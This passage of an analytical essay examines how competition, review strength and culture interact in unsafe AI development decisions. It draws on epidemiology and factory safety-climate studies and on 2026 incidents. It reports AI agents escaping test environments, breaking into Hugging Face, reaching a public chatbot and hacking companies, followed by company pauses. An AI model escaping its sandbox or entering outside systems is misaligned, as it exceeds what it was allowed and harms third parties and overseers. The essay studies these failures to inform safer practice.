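- The outcome can feed back on the causes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Feedback can also make things worse, as when an unsafe release does no visible harm and managers approve the next one more easily.

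These differences affect which remedy will work. If the harms from two causes simply add up, removing one cause leaves the other's harm in place, but if the causes amplify each other, removing either can prevent most of the harm. If competition leads to unsafe decisions by pushing a company to set a target for daily users, the company can change the target even though it can't eliminate the competition.

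### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

After an accident, people often want to know how much of it was due to each cause. This question has no good answer when causes amplify each other. Suppose these are the chances that a developer makes an unsafe release:

| | Strong review | Weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Little competition | 1% | 5% |
| Intense competition | 5% | 40% |

Competition and weak review each add 4 percentage points to the risk when they occur alone. A developer with both has a risk of 40%, which is 31 points higher than the 9% it would have if the two effects simply added up.

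Removing competition would cut the risk from 40% to 5%, a reduction of 87.5%. Strengthening the review would have the same effect. Both figures are correct, but if we treat them as shares of the blame, they add up to 175%. This sum counts 31 percentage points of risk twice, because either change alone would remove them.

We could make the shares add up by removing the factors one at a time. If we remove competition first, it accounts for 35 points and weak review for only 4, but these figures are swapped if we start with weak review. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 19.5 points. That average would mislead a manager who wanted to know the effect of a stronger review, which is still 35 points.

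Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain it with a model Rothman introduced in 1976. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable, and each condition is a component cause. People tend to call the light switch the cause of the light because it is usually the last thing to change, but the light also needs power, wiring and a working bulb.

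In Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical example, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and drinking for 67%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because some cases need both causes. With more causes the total could be higher, and they point out that it has no upper limit.

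They also describe a real dispute in which people made this mistake. In the 1970s, US government scientists proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that too little was left for work to explain. The estimate may have been too high, but this was a bad argument against it, because a single cancer can have several causes. It would be just as wrong to argue that competition can't matter much at OpenAI because its culture explains most of what went wrong.

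The strength of a cause also depends on how common the causes it interacts with are. In the example of the unsafe releases, intense competition would raise the average risk by about 7 points if 10% of developers had weak review, and by about 32 points if 90% did. The same competition would look more than four times as powerful in the second case. An estimate of competition's effect in aviation, where outside review is strong, may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in AI.

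### One decision and many

These percentages describe a category of decisions, so they could show that competition makes unsafe releases more common, but not that it caused a particular release. Under Rothman and Greenland's counterfactual test, something caused a particular event if it came before the event and, with other conditions fixed, the event would have happened later or not at all without it.

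Of every 40 unsafe releases by developers with both problems, at least 35 would not have happened without competition. Nobody could tell from the percentages which releases would have happened anyway.

The test also gives a strange answer when an event has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a chief executive would approve a release to beat a rival, and would also approve it to please investors before a stock market listing. The release would still happen if just the rival or just the listing were absent, so the test implies that neither caused it.

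One solution is to imagine removing both the rival and the listing. The release then doesn't happen, so the two caused it together. We have to exclude any factor that isn't needed for this result, or irrelevant details such as the colour of the office carpet could count as part of the cause. Another solution is to describe the event more precisely. Perhaps the listing alone would have led to a release in June, but the rival brought it forward to April and cut two months of testing. The rival was then a cause of the April release, because Rothman and Greenland's definition includes causes that only make something happen sooner.

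Overdetermination may partly explain OpenAI's decision of June 27. The alert's link to a hacking test, pressure from executives to move quickly and doubt about who could stop the test may each have been enough to keep it going. If so, an investigator who considered them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. OpenAI would also have to fix all three to prevent a repeat, whereas with amplification it could fix only the easiest one.

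Data on many companies can't always show which situation applies. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) demonstrates this with two imaginary people, and the same reasoning works for two developers. The first makes an unsafe release if it faces intense competition, has weak review, or both. The second does so only if both factors are present. Either factor alone therefore leads to one unsafe release between them, and both factors together lead to two.

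The effects seem to add up, with each factor contributing 50%. But the figures would be the same if the first developer responded only to competition and the second only to weak review, with no overdetermination or amplification. Distinguishing this pattern from one that includes both would require looking at how each developer made its decision.

### Company and team climate in 36 factories

Researchers have directly measured effects across levels in other industries. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 teams at 36 metal, food, plastics and chemical factories. The workers answered one set of questions about how seriously top managers took safety and another about their own supervisor. Over the next three months, observers visited each team seven times, at random, and recorded how much of the behaviour they saw was safe.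 The average was 66%.

Zohar and Luria found that teams behaved more safely in factories where top managers seemed to care about safety, but the link was weak. After allowing for how dangerous the factory was, this company climate accounted for about 5% of the variation in behaviour. Adding team climate, or how much supervisors seemed to care about safety, raised the share explained to 19%, and company climate no longer made a detectable difference of its own. Company climate seems to have affected behaviour through the supervisors.

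Top managers still matter, since teams tended to have a better climate when the company did (the correlation was 0.41). But a supervisor can praise or criticise someone every day, while pay rises and promotions are rare. Workers may therefore learn what the company really wants mainly from their supervisor. If an AI developer tells all its staff that they may pause a test, an engineer may still be reluctant to do so if their team leader shows annoyance at every delay.

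Zohar and Luria also found that company climate predicted team climate better where the work was routine and followed detailed procedures, which leave supervisors less room to interpret the company's priorities. The effect was small, and including it raised the explained variation in team climate from 22% to 25%. Research on new AI models is far from routine, so supervisors may interpret official priorities quite differently from one team to another.

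Some supervisors may also protect their teams from a poor company climate. Where a team's climate differed sharply from the company's, it was better in 84% of cases. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter about safety more readily than one who is laxer. However, the 84% figure is weak evidence because it probably depends on how they compared the two scales. The average team score was lower than the average company score (3.37 against 3.69 out of 5).

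The study has other limits. The same workers rated both their supervisor and top management, so having a good supervisor may have improved their opinion of the whole company. The study also did not assign supervisors or policies at random. But independent observers recorded the behaviour, and Zohar's earlier experiment, which changed how supervisors acted, supports the last step, from supervisor to worker.

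Company-level effects are harder to establish because even a large survey may include few companies. Zohar and Luria report that teams differed less from one another when workers agreed about top management's priorities, but the correlation was only −0.19, which could easily be due to chance with 36 factories. A study of leading AI developers would have far fewer companies to compare.

### Similar incidents at four companies

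In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment on their own. Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, according to Axios. Meta's model got online because an independent testing company had set up its systems wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

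If each of the four companies had an independent 20% chance of such an incident that year, the chance that all four would have one was about 1 in 600. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of all four was 41%. The risk was therefore probably high at every company, and the culture of any one company can't easily explain that. Amodei also warned against dismissing the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure.

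This could be because the companies all faced intense competition and little outside control, and their models had all recently become good at hacking. The models' new hacking ability may be enough to explain the timing, but not why several companies failed to check whether their tests were connected to the internet. Some of the clustering may also come from reporting, because OpenAI's disclosure gave its rivals a reason to search their own records.

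Comparing these companies can also hide the effect of whatever they share. Rothman and Greenland describe a type of chicken that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in just one and concludes that genes are the cause. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed but varies the feed, concludes that the cause is diet. Leading AI developers all face strong competition, just as the first farmer's chickens all eat yellow corn. A researcher who compared them might attribute every difference to culture, even if no incident would have happened without competition.

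Common pressures may explain why every company had an incident, but differences between companies can also matter. OpenAI's incident was the most serious of those Amodei compared, and its staff had seen several warnings. The company's communication failures may help explain why its incident became so serious.

### What came before the pauses

Developers also made different choices under similar competition. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic said in a report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market, and Axios noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public, so neither competition nor reputation would have predicted this difference.

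The order of events gives some clues about what did matter:

| Decision | Earlier incidents | Earlier pressure from staff | Earlier moves by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced August 18) | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Senior departures and the open letter of July 28 | Anthropic had just said it did not need to pause |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | An agent reached the internet on September 20 | Calls for a pause after Coxon resigned on September 8 | Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12 |
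| Anthropic delays training its next model (announced November 30) | Incidents at several companies, though Amodei said none prompted the delay | The same calls in September | Both of OpenAI's pauses |

The dates help show which step followed from each of the two reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its leading models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It concluded only on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The incident was therefore enough to explain the first step, and the framework's written threshold for a Critical rating was probably enough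 to explain the slowdown of Astra.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release is harder to attribute to a single cause. The framework required a halt at the Critical threshold, and after a public disaster OpenAI had less freedom to interpret that rule in its own favour. Either reason might have been enough.

Staff may also have contributed to the pause. At least four senior people who had worked on safety, ethics or OpenAI's mission had recently left, and Freedman argued that without a pause, more researchers would have left. OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in computing use, estimating that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

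OpenAI responded more cautiously in September than it had earlier in the year. In late May, staff noticed agents on the internet against the rules, but testing continued for weeks. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause lasted until October 1. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

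Competition had not eased between May and September, so it can't explain the change. Several other things had changed at once, including public scrutiny, monitoring and pressure from staff. OpenAI's explanation also points to its safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because these assumptions were in writing, the people who wanted to continue had to repair the safety case first. OpenAI might still have paused without one after such a difficult summer, but the written assumptions made the problem much harder to dismiss.

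In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay reflected a higher standard of safety and that no specific incident had prompted it, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WSOC-TV. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading and six days after Mills reported that many staff feared the unreleased models.

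Anthropic made the decision well before the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing for investors on October 26. Neither the listing nor the November reports about staff can have caused the original decision. The September staff protests, OpenAI's pauses and the Hugging Face break-in all came early enough to have influenced it, and Amodei had named the break-in in September as one of two reasons for wanting a slower pace. A rival's accident may therefore have slowed Anthropic more than any incident of its own, although Anthropic had also stopped some training for several weeks after intrusions by its own models.

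Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company itself decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. It also kept releasing products throughout the autumn. But a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

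Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since index funds had to buy the shares that day, but investors clearly did not see the delay as a disaster. How much a pause hurts a company depends on its competitive position. In late September Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could hold back its next large models because it was ahead.

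The clearest example of a rival's influence is a decision about access for outside evaluators. On September 12, Amodei promised them the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman called this a great idea the same day and wrote that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Altman was explicitly responding to Amodei's promise, so we don't have to infer the cause from the dates. But a company gives up much less by promising access than by stopping work.

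An incident came before each of the three decisions, but an incident alone was not enough. OpenAI's staff saw serious warnings in May, June and early July, but no comparable pause followed. In the later incidents, either people outside the company knew about the problem or staff had a written rule for interpreting it. This may explain the difference, but three decisions at two companies are too few to test it.

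### A study that could separate the causes

Most research on unsafe decisions starts from disasters, partly because organisations that have not failed keep their records private, as Barkett and colleagues note. Researchers who study only failures cannot tell whether a cause makes failure more likely or is just as common in organisations that have not failed.

In the earlier example, if the four groups had equal numbers of developers, 78% of unsafe releases would come from developers with both intense competition and weak review. But a researcher who saw only the unsafe releases would find the same 78% if the two factors were harmless and 78% of all developers happened to have both. Studying only failures also misses the causes that prevent harm, such as a stubborn engineer who stops a dangerous release, because there is no accident to investigate.

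A better study would follow decisions from the start. It could examine each decision to continue, pause, release or hold back after a serious alert or a worrying test result. Staff would write down what they knew, how likely they thought serious harm was, who could stop the work, how close the deadline was and what they decided, before anyone knew the outcome. Some of this paperwork should already exist, because OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

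An outside body would keep a dated copy so that nobody could improve it later. The study would have to include near misses and every case where staff refused to go ahead. To avoid outcome bias, reviewers who did not know the outcome would then judge whether the risk had been justified.

Researchers could compare several developers if they all used the same form. They could also survey staff about pressures at different levels. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* is a possible template because it examines how individual workload, company safety climate and company production pressure together relate to risky behaviour.

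The study would need to cover many decisions. Suppose staff continue without finding the cause of an alert 20% of the time under low pressure and 30% under high pressure. Researchers would need about 580 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They would need about 2,600 to find out whether weak review adds another ten percentage points to the effect of pressure, and more if decisions by the same team tend to be similar.

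Alerts could supply such numbers, but with only four or five leading developers, researchers could not separate the effect of culture from the other differences between companies such as Anthropic and Meta. They could learn more from changes inside each company. For example, they could check whether a team becomes less cautious in the fortnight after a rival's major release. This would be a useful test because the team does not choose the release date.

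Drills would give stronger evidence. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, and some of these attempts could produce realistic alerts. If the company randomly assigned each drill to either the days just before a deadline or a quiet week, a difference in how staff responded would show the effect of the deadline. Too many drills might teach staff to ignore alerts, so the company would have to run them sparingly.

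The main obstacle is access. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that outside evaluators have not received the full access developers promised, partly because companies have intellectual property to protect. A developer might also worry that an attorney general would demand the records, and its staff might then write them with a lawyer in mind. The researchers would need legal protection for the records, like the rule that keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages.
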